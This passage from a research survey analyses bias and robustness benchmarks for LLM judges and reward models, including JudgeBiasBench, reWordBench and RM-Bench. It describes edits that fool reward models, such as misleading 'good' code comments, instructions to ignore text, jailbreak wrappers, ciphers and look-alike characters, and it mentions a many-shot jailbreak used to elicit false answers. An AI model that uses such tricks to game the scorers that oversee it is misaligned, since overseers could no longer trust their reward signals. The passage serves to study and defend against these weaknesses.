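BiasScope accepted biases that raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's error rate on JudgeBench, and JudgeBench-Pro uses the same 620 questions. This overlap would exaggerate the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the final comparison does not include that model. For the other judges, the main problem is that nobody knows whether the ten biases have similar effects on other kinds of questions. Lai and colleagues acknowledge their reliance on a single benchmark as a limitation. The 1,178 pairs are also less varied than 1,178 separate questions would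 be, because one question can appear with up to ten different edits.

The comparison does show that biases found with little compute in a 1.5-billion-parameter model yielded pairs that much larger commercial judges got wrong. Filtering by Qwen3-32B presumably explains part of this, and results on the 6,200 unfiltered drafts would show how much.

### A benchmark built from a fixed list

Zhou and colleagues published JudgeBiasBench in March 2026, a month after BiasScope. It starts from twelve biases chosen in advance. Seven concern the content or style of a response: length, authority, "beauty" (attractive formatting), assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. Two concern statements about gender and race. The last three involve the order of the responses, a claim about what most people prefer, and a phrase between the responses that makes the second look like a considered revision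 of the first.

Zhou and colleagues started from existing preference pairs and, except when testing length, used only those in which the rejected response was at most twice as long as the chosen one. For the seven content and style biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both responses, adding the attribute being tested to the worse one and weakening or removing it in the better one. BiasScope edits only the wrong answer, so the rewriter can improve that answer alone. Rewriting both responses reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

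Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten pairs again, and the researchers discarded any pair in which it now judged the other response better. This left 4,504 test pairs, between 291 and 500 for each bias. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that the attribute was present in 95% and that the originally better response was still better in 97%. Sycophancy was the hardest attribute to add, with a success rate of 81% on 16 pairs.

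One discarded example shows why the second check is necessary. A user writes, "I want to argue with you", and the better response simply agrees to a civil debate. The rewriter was supposed to improve only the formatting of the worse response, but it produced a well-organised guide to arguing productively, which the checking model judged more useful than the better response.

JudgeBiasBench covers eleven LLM judges and seven reward models. The share of correct rankings reversed ranged from 10.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 42.4% (Prometheus-7B, a model trained for judging) among the judges, and from 11.4% to 26.6% among the reward models. Unlike JudgeBench-Pro, JudgeBiasBench reports each bias separately, and the differences are large. Among the reward models, pairs testing authority bias reversed 3.5% to 12.4% of correct rankings, while pairs testing attractive formatting reversed 20.4% to 50.2%.

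The race pairs reversed 18.0% to 55.0% of the reward models' correct rankings, but some of this effect may not be about race. The researchers made the pairs by putting a sentence such as "I am black" in front of the better response. This sentence is irrelevant to a question about decimals, for example, and a reward model might lower the score of any response that opens with an irrelevant personal statement. Repeating the test with a neutral sentence of the same length as a control would show how much of the effect is due to race.

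The content and style pairs in JudgeBiasBench, like those in JudgeBench-Pro, are all conflict pairs, so they can't expose a model that penalises the attribute wherever it appears. Zhou and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B on similar pairs, and its flip share was 9.3%, compared with 31.2% for a version trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy rose from 77.2% on the original test pairs to 83.7% after the biases were added. Adding a spurious attribute shouldn't make an unbiased model more accurate, so this model apparently learned to treat the added attributes as evidence that a response is worse.

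Testing a fixed list of biases remains the usual approach. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026) tests seven types of bias, four of them with existing datasets. Its three new sets cover authority, confidence and formatting, with 500 pairs each. Llama-3.3-70B edits both responses in these pairs to make the incorrect answer look better and the correct one look worse. In the formatting set, for example, the incorrect answer has equations and step headings, while the correct one is in plain text.

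### What the search added to the list

The clearest test of automatic discovery would compare JudgeBench-Pro results for already familiar biases with results for new ones. Lai and colleagues don't name the ten biases they used or report results by bias, so this comparison isn't possible. The best substitute is the detailed results for Qwen3-8B on the ordinary JudgeBench questions.

The five strongest biases for that judge were preferences for elaboration, educational detail, apparent precision, educational value and added explanations, which each raised the error rate by 8.4 to 10.1 points. All five are closely related to length and concreteness, which are both on the list of twelve. The search added some detail, since elaboration raised the error rate by 10.1 points and length alone by only 6.8, but a researcher using an existing list would have found roughly the same biases.

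Other biases the search found are less like those on any standard list. One is a preference for responses that claim abilities the assistant lacks, such as adding a reminder to the user's calendar. Another is moral licensing. Its definition gives the example of a response that explains how to create fake news and includes ethical warnings. JudgeBench contains nothing similar, so the search tested this bias on mathematics, logic, code and factual questions. The weak result for Qwen3-8B may therefore be poor evidence of how common the bias is. As with triple spaces, the effect may depend heavily on the topic, and a fair test would use requests for harmful content.

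Some of the automatically found biases are judgment errors rather than biases in the sense used here. "Algorithm misidentification bias" describes a case where Qwen2.5-1.5B mistook a simple program for finding prime numbers for a more sophisticated one. "Numerical bias", accepted for Qwen3-8B, is described partly as a tendency to make calculation errors. The teacher could answer that no bias was involved, but it seems to have reported biases too readily.

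The teacher's instructions also influenced what it found. They include length bias, with a full definition, as an example of a correct answer that the teacher must not copy. Lai and colleagues ran one round of the search on three judges with a starting list of only social biases, such as racial and gender stereotypes. The results for all three included length bias, worded exactly as in the example. In the main experiment, length was one of the 14 biases accepted for Qwen3-8B, although it was already on the starting list.

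The same experiment found almost no social biases, and Lai and colleagues suggest that judges are largely unaffected by them. JudgeBiasBench casts doubt on this, because LLM judges reversed between 12.7% and 40.4% of their correct verdicts on its race pairs, although the control missing from the reward model results is missing here too. A search can only find biases that its data brings out, and the rejected responses in RewardBench may rarely trigger social biases, which a fixed list can test for directly.

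Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B provides better evidence for the value of discovery, because Wang and colleagues searched it for biases and JudgeBiasBench also covers it. None of the benchmark's twelve biases resembles the model's preference for triple spaces. The search also found a bias involving invented quotations from officials. JudgeBiasBench includes authority bias, but its authority pairs reversed only 3.6% of the model's correct rankings, one of the lowest figures in the benchmark. That result alone would suggest that appeals to authority hardly affect the model.

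The two results are compatible. The search covered one kind of prompt, questions about made-up events. The bonus for a quotation is also small compared with the typical quality gap in JudgeBiasBench's pairs, so it would rarely change the ranking. The search found a weakness that the fixed list missed, partly because it measured scores on matched pairs instead of counting reversed rankings.

As of October 2026, JudgeBench-Pro appears to have no counterpart for reward models. JudgeBiasBench tests reward models, but with a fixed list of biases. Wang and colleagues produced their pairs through a search, but these pairs are evidence about one model and have no companion pairs that differ in quality. *RewardExplainer* added automatically found biases to worse responses, but used the results for training.

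BiasScope couldn't fill this gap without changes, because it relies on the judge's explanations of its mistakes, and a reward model outputs only a number. The proposal step would have to work from scores, as it does in the search by Wang and colleagues. The finished JudgeBench-Pro pairs are easier to reuse, since a reward model can score the correct and incorrect responses separately. If someone also scored the unedited responses, the results would at least show whether biases found in a small judge also mislead reward models.

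## How do reward models fare when the wording changes and the meaning does not?

JudgeBench-Pro and JudgeBiasBench start from named biases and add them to the worse response. reWordBench, which Wu and colleagues published in March 2025, edits items from RewardBench in ways that should not change which response is better, such as rephrasing the text or adding typos. Most of these edits do not start from a named bias. The benchmark then measures how far a reward model's accuracy falls.

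### Twenty-eight ways to edit an item

The benchmark has 28 transformations in three groups. Nine "controlled" ones put the original text into a fixed template that adds, for example, ten quotation marks on each side, a random web address or empty phrases such as "and true is true". Ten "naturalistic" ones imitate the noise in real text, including paraphrases, typos and speech recognition errors. The other nine apply only to code, mathematics or safety items. The table gives one example from each group.

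| Group | Transformation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Spaces around punctuation | Dolphin and shark. | Dolphin and shark . |
| Naturalistic | Paraphrase | Name two animal species that live in the ocean. | Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea. |
| Domain-specific | Swapped answer formats | Right answer in a LaTeX box, wrong answer under an "Answer" heading | Right answer under the heading, wrong answer in the box |

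The first two examples come from the same item, whose prompt asks for two animals. The better response is "Dolphin and shark", and the worse response names three animals.

Ideally, a reward model would give almost the same score to two texts with the same meaning. But few edits leave quality exactly unchanged, so Wu and colleagues compare rankings and report the drop in ranking accuracy as their main result. For example, putting ten quotation marks around a response makes it uglier, which may justify a slightly lower score. If both responses have the quotation marks, the better one should still rank first.

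This drop measures only the net effect, so it can miss changes in individual rankings. QRM-Llama3.1-8B, one of the reward models in the study, ranked 71% of pairs correctly before the empty phrases were added and 83% afterwards. At least 12% of its rankings must have changed, but this measure shows no loss. The drop can also be zero when many rankings change but the effects cancel out. As with the flip share, reporting the changes in each direction would help.

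### Results for ten leading models

Wu and colleagues tested seven classifier reward models, which output a score, and three generative ones, which work like LLM judges. All ten were near the top of RewardBench in December 2024 and have between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy before and after ten of the transformations for three classifiers and, in the last column, one generative model. The starting accuracies vary because some transformations apply only to certain items.

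| Transformation | Skywork-Llama 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Gemma 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 85% → 82% | 93% → 92% |
| Better response placed above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 92% → 83% | 79% → 64% | 95% → 81% |
| Prompt in a simple cipher (Rot-13) | 91% → 66% | 92% → 68% | 79% → 60% | 95% → 86% |
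| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 83% → 66% | 92% → 90% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
| Code: "bad" comments in both responses | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 80% → 60% | 99% → 99% |
| Code: "bad" comments in the better response, "good" in the worse | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |
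| Code: each response followed by the other | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% | 80% → 49% | 99% → 49% |
| Mathematics: answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |

The lightest controlled transformations, which added quotation marks, spaces around punctuation or a Twitter handle, each changed accuracy by about two points or less for nine of the ten models. Adding a copy of the better response to the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it, had a much larger effect, and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B fell from 87% to 44%. Part of that drop may be defensible, since repeating text that the prompt said to ignore could look like a failure to follow instructions.

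In the naturalistic group, paraphrases lowered accuracy more than typing errors did for three of the four models in the table. This is surprising because paraphrases read better than text full of typing errors. Paraphrasing may remove phrasing that these models had rewarded, or it may sometimes remove the detail that made one response better. Look-alike characters are a purer test because a reader can't see the change, but the model processes a Cyrillic "е" and a Latin "e" as different symbols. With these characters, accuracy fell to between 53% and 63% for all four models.

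The code transformations include the clearest evidence of bias. When every line of both responses ended in the comment "bad", Skywork-Llama's accuracy stayed at 93%. Changing the comments in the worse response to "good" lowered it to 22%. Both tests added a comment to every line without affecting what the code does, so the score must depend on the comments' content.

Another transformation adds the rejected code after the chosen code and the chosen code after the rejected code, so both responses contain the same two snippets in opposite orders. This also doesn't change what the code does, because the original snippets all end by returning a result and nothing after that point runs. Skywork-Llama's accuracy was 15%, which means it usually gave the higher score to the response with the correct code at the end, where it has no effect.

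For the safety items, Wu and colleagues put the request inside one of four well-known jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a chatbot break its safety rules. Refusing is still the right response. Skywork-Llama lost at most four points with any of the prompts, but the Self-taught Evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter generative model, fell from 91% to 8% with one of them.

Neither a model's size nor its type reliably protected it against such losses. The classifier with the highest accuracy on the original items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations, so RewardBench may rank models in the wrong order even where it correctly identifies a strong group.

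### The answer format in the mathematics items

In RewardBench's mathematics items, only the correct answers are boxed. Swapping the formats, so that only the wrong answers were boxed, cut Skywork-Llama's accuracy from just above 95% to 73%. Correct answers scored lower and wrong answers scored higher, as one would expect if the model rewards the box.

However, 73% is not the model's accuracy without the artefact. The format helped the correct answer before the swap and helped the wrong answer afterwards, so the true figure probably lies in between. The formulas from the invented quotation example give an estimate, with g again as the quality gap and b now as the bonus for the box:

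$$\Phi(g+b)=0.95,\qquad \Phi(g-b)=0.73$$

Solving these gives g ≈ 1.13 and b ≈ 0.52. Φ(1.13) is about 87%, eight points lower than the original score. For InternLM2, the same calculation gives between 94% and 95%, because the swap hardly affected it. Skywork-Llama scored slightly higher than InternLM2 on the original mathematics items, but without the format difference it would probably be about seven points behind.

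These estimates assume that the box adds a constant amount to the score. Giving both responses the same format would measure the accuracy directly, but reWordBench has no such version.

The swap also can't show where the preference came from. A model might have learned it from data that resembles RewardBench, or from mathematics texts in which boxed answers are usually correct. Either way, a benchmark with the same pattern gives the model a higher score for the bias instead of detecting it. Later benchmarks may have the same problem. *UNMASK* found that an instructional opening is associated with the preferred response in the mathematics section of RewardBench 2, but did not test whether any reward model relies on this.

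### When an edit changes more than the wording

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some transformations do not preserve meaning exactly. They had Llama-3-70B write the paraphrases and checked only a small number by hand. For translation into Spanish and back, conversion to speech and back, and word deletion, they required a similarity of at least 0.7 between the embeddings of the old and new texts. That threshold can miss small but important changes. In the paper's example, speech conversion turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark" and "sharks" into "sharps". If word deletion removed "two" from the request for two ocean animals, the response with three animals would no longer be wrong.

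Such errors matter most in RewardBench's Chat Hard section, where the worse response often fails on one detail of the instruction. If a paraphrase loses that detail, a changed ranking isn't an error by the reward model. The remedy is to have people rank a sample of the edited pairs and discard transformations that often change the human ranking too.

The ciphers raise a different objection, because a model can fail on them without being biased. Rot-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and Rot-2 shifts letters by two places. Only the prompt is in cipher, so a model that can't decode it has to compare two readable answers to an unknown question, and a wrong choice is then an error of judgment. Wu and colleagues included Rot-13 because it is common in internet text, and added the rarer Rot-2 to see how much familiarity helps. The Self-taught Evaluator scored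 78% with Rot-13 and 67% with Rot-2, so familiarity probably matters. But the example prompt printed for Rot-2 wrongly describes it as a shift of 13 places, which would make decoding harder if the benchmark used that wording.

Six of the seven classifiers still ranked 59% to 66% of the RewardBench pairs correctly when the prompts were written in the Rot-2 cipher. Either they partly decoded the prompts, or many RewardBench pairs can be ranked without knowing the question. The seventh, GRM-Llama3-8B, ranked only 19% correctly. A classifier that simply didn't know the question would get about 50%, so something else must have lowered the scores of the better responses, but the test doesn't show what.

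To measure bias, it would be better to report the ciphers separately than to include them in the average. The comments and swapped formats are more relevant because they leave the prompt readable and the correct verdict clear.

### Training a model to score paraphrases alike

Wu and colleagues also tried to make reward models more robust. They trained one on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human ratings, and had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each response. For a response y with rating s and paraphrase ỹ, the training loss is

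$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term pulls the score towards the human rating, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of the response and its paraphrase. The weight α was 10 in the main experiments. The second term would not work alone, because a model could minimise it by giving every response the same score.

The table compares this "regularised" model with a standard one trained without the second term. Each drop is averaged over the transformations that apply to the category.

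| Category | Standard model | Drop in points | Regularised model | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 15.3 | 90.5% → 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 16.6 | 66.4% → 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 9.2 | 78.9% → 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 20.7 | 84.9% → 69.1% | 15.8 |

The smaller drops overstate the improvement. On Chat Hard, the drop shrank by 7.9 points, but 4.2 of those points come from lower accuracy on the original items. Accuracy on the transformed items rose by only 3.6 points. On Safety, the regularised model had a smaller drop even though its accuracy was lower by 5.7 points on the original items and 2.2 points on the transformed ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 contains no explicit safety examples.

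They regard accuracy on the transformed items as the better guide to quality, since a model can do well on the originals by exploiting artefacts. This is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the pattern of losses very well. On the original items, the regularised model lost only 1.7 points in Reasoning, which includes the mathematics problems with the known artefact, but 5.7 in Safety, where they identify none. Some of the loss may be a real decline in the model's ability to tell responses apart.

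The penalty seems to help more than extra data alone. When Wu and colleagues used the same paraphrases as ordinary training examples, the Chat Hard drop was 12.9 points. The benefit also extended to edits absent from training. On Chat Hard, the average drop for transformations other than paraphrasing fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop for paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. This may be because some Chat Hard paraphrases change which response is better, and training cannot and should not remove that part of the drop. An LLM judge also rated outputs produced with the regularised model as better.

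### Later results

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents CROME, a training method that doesn't need a list of spurious attributes. The researchers have Gemini 2.0 Flash identify five qualities that make a response good, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrite responses to be better or worse in one of these qualities, rather than paraphrase them. These pairs teach the model which qualities should affect the score. To teach it to ignore other differences, the researchers also attach two responses to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither response answers the new question, so their differences in style and length should not matter.

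The table compares reward models built on Gemma-2-9B and trained in three ways. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, some with responses taken from other questions. The pairwise models take both responses as input together, while the Bradley-Terry models score each one separately.

| Training | Pairwise: RewardBench | Pairwise: reWordBench | Bradley-Terry: RewardBench | Bradley-Terry: reWordBench |
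|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2% | 60.0% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| CROME | 87.8% | 72.7% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

The pairwise CROME model beat RRM by 8.0 points on reWordBench, although the paper elsewhere gives the gain as 9.1 or 7.02. It did better on 21 of the 23 transformations compared. Unlike the regularised model, it also improved on the original items.

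For the same reason, not all of the gain comes from robustness. The Bradley-Terry version of CROME beat the standard model by 8.3 points on reWordBench, but it was also 6.3 points ahead on RewardBench. The gap between scores on the two benchmarks therefore narrowed by only about 2 points, compared with about 6 for the pairwise version. This comparison is rough because the two averages cover different mixes of items.

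The quality of the rewriting also matters. When Gemma-3-27B did the rewriting instead of Gemini, the pairwise model scored 67.9% on reWordBench and its lead over RRM shrank to 3.2 points. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the rewriter's knowledge, but the loss of almost five points suggests that this knowledge contributed.

These scores can't be compared directly with the original ones. The reWordBench data was not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper's description and used OpenAI models for the paraphrases, translations and speech conversion. The lack of public data may also be why there seem to be no reWordBench scores from 2026.

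The closest newer evidence is *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench with ten edits, several similar to those in reWordBench. It tests whether an edit significantly lowers a model's confidence, defined as the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins. This can reveal a weakness before any ranking changes. On the chat items, translating the responses into another language significantly lowered confidence in 22 models, and replacing key words with synonyms did so in 20.

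Their results include Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which Wang and colleagues found the triple-space bias. Substituting synonyms lowered its confidence by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Making both responses longer raised it by 0.38, and formatting both more heavily raised it by 0.49. The test counts only decreases as a problem, but the increases show that the model's confidence also depends on presentation.

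Paraphrases also affect reward models that judge more than text. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) rewords the instruction given to vision-language reward models but keeps the recorded behaviour the same. Some models were more accurate on average than others but changed their verdicts more often when the instruction was reworded. Two specialised reward models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, were more consistent than the general-purpose models, most of which were larger.

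Good results on fixed edits may still overstate robustness. Wu and colleagues designed their transformations without targeting any particular model, and they expect targeted edits to cause larger drops. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training on simple text manipulations appeared to protect reward models, but much of the protection disappeared when the attack searched through more possible edits.

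### Adding triple spaces as a transformation

A newly found surface bias can become another transformation. Triple spaces, for example, are easy to insert with a short script. That script should skip code, as the transformation that adds spaces around punctuation does, because spacing can change how a program runs.

The simplest version would put triple spaces in both responses, but like any change made to both, it would miss a bonus that they receive equally. The small drops for spaces around punctuation are therefore weak evidence that spacing doesn't affect reward models' scores. Zang and colleagues also tested such spaces, but only in the prompt, where they significantly lowered confidence in just 3 of the 26 models.

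A better design would follow the code comments and include one version that edits both responses and one that edits only the worse response. A third version, with unusual spacing only in the better response, would show whether a model penalises that spacing.

The results should also be reported separately for each topic, because Wang and colleagues found that triple spaces raise the reward on some topics and lower it on others.

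Even where the spaces raise the reward, the increase is small compared with the effect of a typical difference in quality. Most rankings would probably stay the same, so the benchmark should report the change in score as well as the change in accuracy.

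## How do style-controlled pairs separate content from presentation?

Most edits in reWordBench change both responses in the same way. RM-Bench, which Liu and colleagues released in October 2024, varies correctness and presentation separately. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a correct response and a flawed one, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown.

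### Nine comparisons from six responses

A reward model scores all six responses to a prompt. Pairing each correct version with each flawed version gives nine comparisons, which form a matrix:

| Correct response | Flawed: concise | Flawed: detailed | Flawed: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

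The correct response should win all nine comparisons. The pairs on the diagonal are same-style pairs, and their average is the normal accuracy. The pairs above the diagonal are conflict pairs, in which the flawed response is longer or more heavily formatted, and they give the hard accuracy. The pairs below the diagonal, in which the correct response has the richer style, give the easy accuracy.

The scores for Schrödinger's cat illustrate two of these cases. The reward model passes the normal comparison by only 0.01 points (4.48 to 4.47). It fails the hard comparison because the flawed explanation with the extra phrase scores 4.66.

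A reward model that ignored content and always preferred the richer style would get 100% on easy comparisons, 0% on hard ones and about 50% on normal ones. A model that guessed would get 50% on all three. Both average 50%, so the average can't distinguish them, but the distance between easy and hard accuracy can. In the additive model used for the invented quotation, half that distance (after reversing Φ) estimates the bonus b for the richer style:

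$$b \approx \tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(\text{easy}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{hard})\big]$$

The estimate is rough, because the step from concise to detailed may earn a different bonus from the step to Markdown.

### Making and checking the flawed responses

Liu and colleagues wanted flawed responses that were hard to recognise by their style, so they mostly used one model, GPT-4o, to write both responses in each pair. They produced the errors differently for chat, for code and mathematics, and for safety.

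For chat, they took prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, and removed 286 that did not depend on facts, which left 519. GPT-4o wrote the correct responses. To make it write flawed responses containing false statements, they used a many-shot jailbreak, a long prompt with 23 examples of corrupted sentences. One example gives the human knee three cruciate ligaments instead of two. People then checked that the correct response was accurate and that the flawed one contained an error, and dropped the prompt if either check failed.

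For code and mathematics, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times with random sampling, and the researchers kept one right and one wrong answer. They checked programs with unit tests and mathematics against known solutions. These labels are reliable, but the two responses are separate attempts, so they can differ in method and wording as well as correctness. Of the 984 code prompts, 228 remained. For mathematics, the paper reports 447 starting prompts and 529 final items, which can't both be right if each prompt yields one item.

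In 157 of the safety items, the prompt sounds alarming but is harmless, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response helps, and the flawed one is a refusal that GPT-4o wrote under an over-cautious system prompt. In the other 284, the prompt is harmful and the correct response is a refusal. The flawed responses for these items come from an "uncensored" 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so a reward model could partly rely on recognising that model's writing.

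The size of the chat domain is also unclear. The first version of the paper gives 183 items in the text and 129 in a table, and only 129 brings the total to 1,327. But the chat scores published at launch fit 183 items. For example, the leading model's hard accuracy of 33.88% equals 186 of 549 comparisons (three per item), and no whole number out of 387, the total for 129 items, gives that figure. The chat scores in *BiasReducer*, from September 2026, fit 129 items. Liu and colleagues probably removed 54 items after computing their results, so older and newer chat scores seem to come from different sets.

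### The launch results

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table shows five of them, with each figure averaged over the four domains.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
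| Tulu-2.5-13B (Chatbot Arena) | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 52.2% |

The Skywork model had the highest average, but its accuracy on hard comparisons was 46.6%, which is worse than guessing. Twelve others in the top 20 also did worse than guessing on these comparisons. These figures date from 2024, and newer models have since done better. Liu and colleagues' 2025 abstract incorrectly describes 46.6% as an average for state-of-the-art models.

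The Skywork model's average hard accuracy of 46.6% is well above its accuracy in three of the four domains. It scored 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, which implies about 93% in safety. In chat, the formula above gives a style bonus of about 1.0, and the normal accuracy of 80.0% implies a quality gap of about 0.8, so style outweighed correctness in the average hard chat comparison.

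BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average but opposite style preferences. SOLAR does better when the correct response is the plainer one, which suggests a bias towards short or unformatted text. It also had the second-highest hard accuracy of the models at launch, and the model just ahead of it shows the same pattern. High hard accuracy by itself therefore doesn't prove that a model is free of style bias.

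The Tulu model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, comes close to judging by style alone. It got 87.0% of easy comparisons right but just over half of the normal ones.

Some of the failures are errors in judging correctness. Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, so Liu and colleagues could check whether its correctness scores reflected the mistakes. Correct responses scored clearly higher on correctness than flawed ones in safety, but the two groups largely overlapped in mathematics and code.

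### Does only the style change?

The matrix isolates presentation only if the three versions of a response have the same content. GPT-4o's original responses were detailed and formatted in Markdown, so Liu and colleagues produced the other two versions by having it remove the Markdown and then summarise the plain text. The table gives average lengths in tokens, with correct responses first and flawed ones second.

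| Domain | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
| Safety | 25 / 29 | 172 / 183 | 385 / 438 |
| Mathematics | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
| Code | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |

A 40-token summary can't contain everything in a response ten times as long. For the prompt "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?", the correct Markdown version describes the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison, and gives the chance of decay, while the concise version is a single sentence. A hard comparison in chat can therefore compare one correct sentence with a long explanation that contains a mistake, so the two differ in completeness as well as style.

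Removing the Markdown also changed the content, although the instruction was to keep the content the same. In the safety domain, the plain versions are less than half as long as the formatted ones, a bigger drop than deleting heading marks and asterisks would cause. The plain version of the cat explanation leaves out the whole description of the apparatus. RM-Bench also has no style that is both short and formatted in Markdown, so it can't measure the effect of formatting by itself.

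Code comes closest to the intended design because every version has to contain the program. Outside code, even the same-style comparisons are not fully matched. In chat, the detailed flawed responses are about 16% longer than the correct ones, so a preference for length could cause some wrong rankings in these comparisons too.

Rewriting can also affect the labels. A summary may leave out the one false detail that made a chat response wrong, or introduce a new error. Liu and colleagues describe checking the responses but don't mention checking them again after rewriting. In one code item, the detailed version of the flawed response falsely claims that Python's rounding function meets the requirement. The concise version omits this claim but keeps the faulty program, so the label still holds, though one sign of the mistake is gone.

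### When a longer response deserves a higher score

This loss of content hardly affects the verdict for mathematics and code, because a longer explanation doesn't make up for a wrong final answer or a program that fails its tests.

In chat, it is less clear that the correct response is the better one. The long explanation of Schrödinger's cat gets one term wrong, but a reader still learns how the experiment works. A reader of the correct sentence learns little beyond the right term. It would be reasonable to prefer the long explanation unless the question was about that term. The annotators checked whether each response contained an error, not which response was better overall. Hard accuracy in chat may therefore exaggerate the bias, and human judgments of overall quality on a sample of these pairs would show by how much.

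In safety, whether a longer response is better depends on the prompt. A detailed answer about a video game is more useful than a brief one, but a detailed plan for robbing a bank is worse than a vague one. A reward model that adds the same bonus for length in both cases will favor the detailed response each time, which is wrong for the robbery plan.

The six responses also allow comparisons that RM-Bench does not use, three between correct versions and three between flawed ones. These would measure the preference for style more directly, since both responses in a pair have the same correctness. But the two responses are not true ties, because the longer one often contains more information.

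If some of the preference for length is legitimate, removing all of it should do harm. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested two existing corrections for length on the reward model FsfairX. One subtracts 0.001 points from the score for each character. The other, locally weighted regression, estimates how the model's scores vary with length and subtracts that variation.

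| Version of FsfairX | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

The regression raised hard accuracy by 30 points and lowered easy accuracy by 29. By the formula above, the style bonus went from about +0.6 to −0.3, so the correction replaced a preference for long responses with a weaker preference for short ones. The milder penalty reduced the bias without reversing it and gave the best overall accuracy. Shinoda and colleagues' own method, which holds a small share of the model's internal activations at typical values, avoided the trade-off but left hard accuracy at 49.0%.

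### Hard comparisons as a target

Several studies from 2026 use the hard comparisons to measure how well debiasing works. *BiasReducer* changes only a reward model's last layer, which turns its internal features into a score. The method first learns how seven attributes, including length, formatting and confidence, appear in those features. It then uses ordinary preference data to find how far it can reduce each attribute's weight without losing much accuracy. For a new dataset, it uses the test responses themselves to select the attributes that most influence the scores, without seeing which responses are correct.

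Combining several such edits raised the average hard accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%. Accuracy rose most on Chat, from 26.1% to 44.8%. The main results leave out easy and normal accuracy, so they don't show whether the models became neutral or, like the regression-corrected FsfairX, started to favour plain responses.

The starting figure of 52.5% is above chance only because the researchers weighted every comparison equally. RM-Bench's own scoring weights its four domains equally, and under that scoring the same five models start at 46.0% and rise to 56.6%. Hard accuracies from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even on the same test data.

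*BiasReducer* also introduced Arena-StyleConflict, a set of 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which the voter chose the shorter response. The conversations are all single-turn, in English and without code, and every vote had a clear winner. The pairs use the original responses, so no content was lost through summarizing. The five models averaged 32.8% before the edits and 50.8% afterwards. RM-Mistral-7B rose from 20.3% to 56.1%.

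However, this selection makes the scores hard to interpret. The shorter response is correct in every pair, so a rule that always picks the shorter one gets 100%. The set also includes atypical votes. If 70% of people prefer the longer response in some kind of pair, the other 30% of votes still qualify, and a reward model that always agrees with the majority gets all of those pairs wrong.

A small test of how the edited reward model affects policies is more encouraging. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B separately with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B. The edited version led to shorter responses (285 words on average instead of 331), and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality slightly higher (4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29).

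### Reweighting the training data

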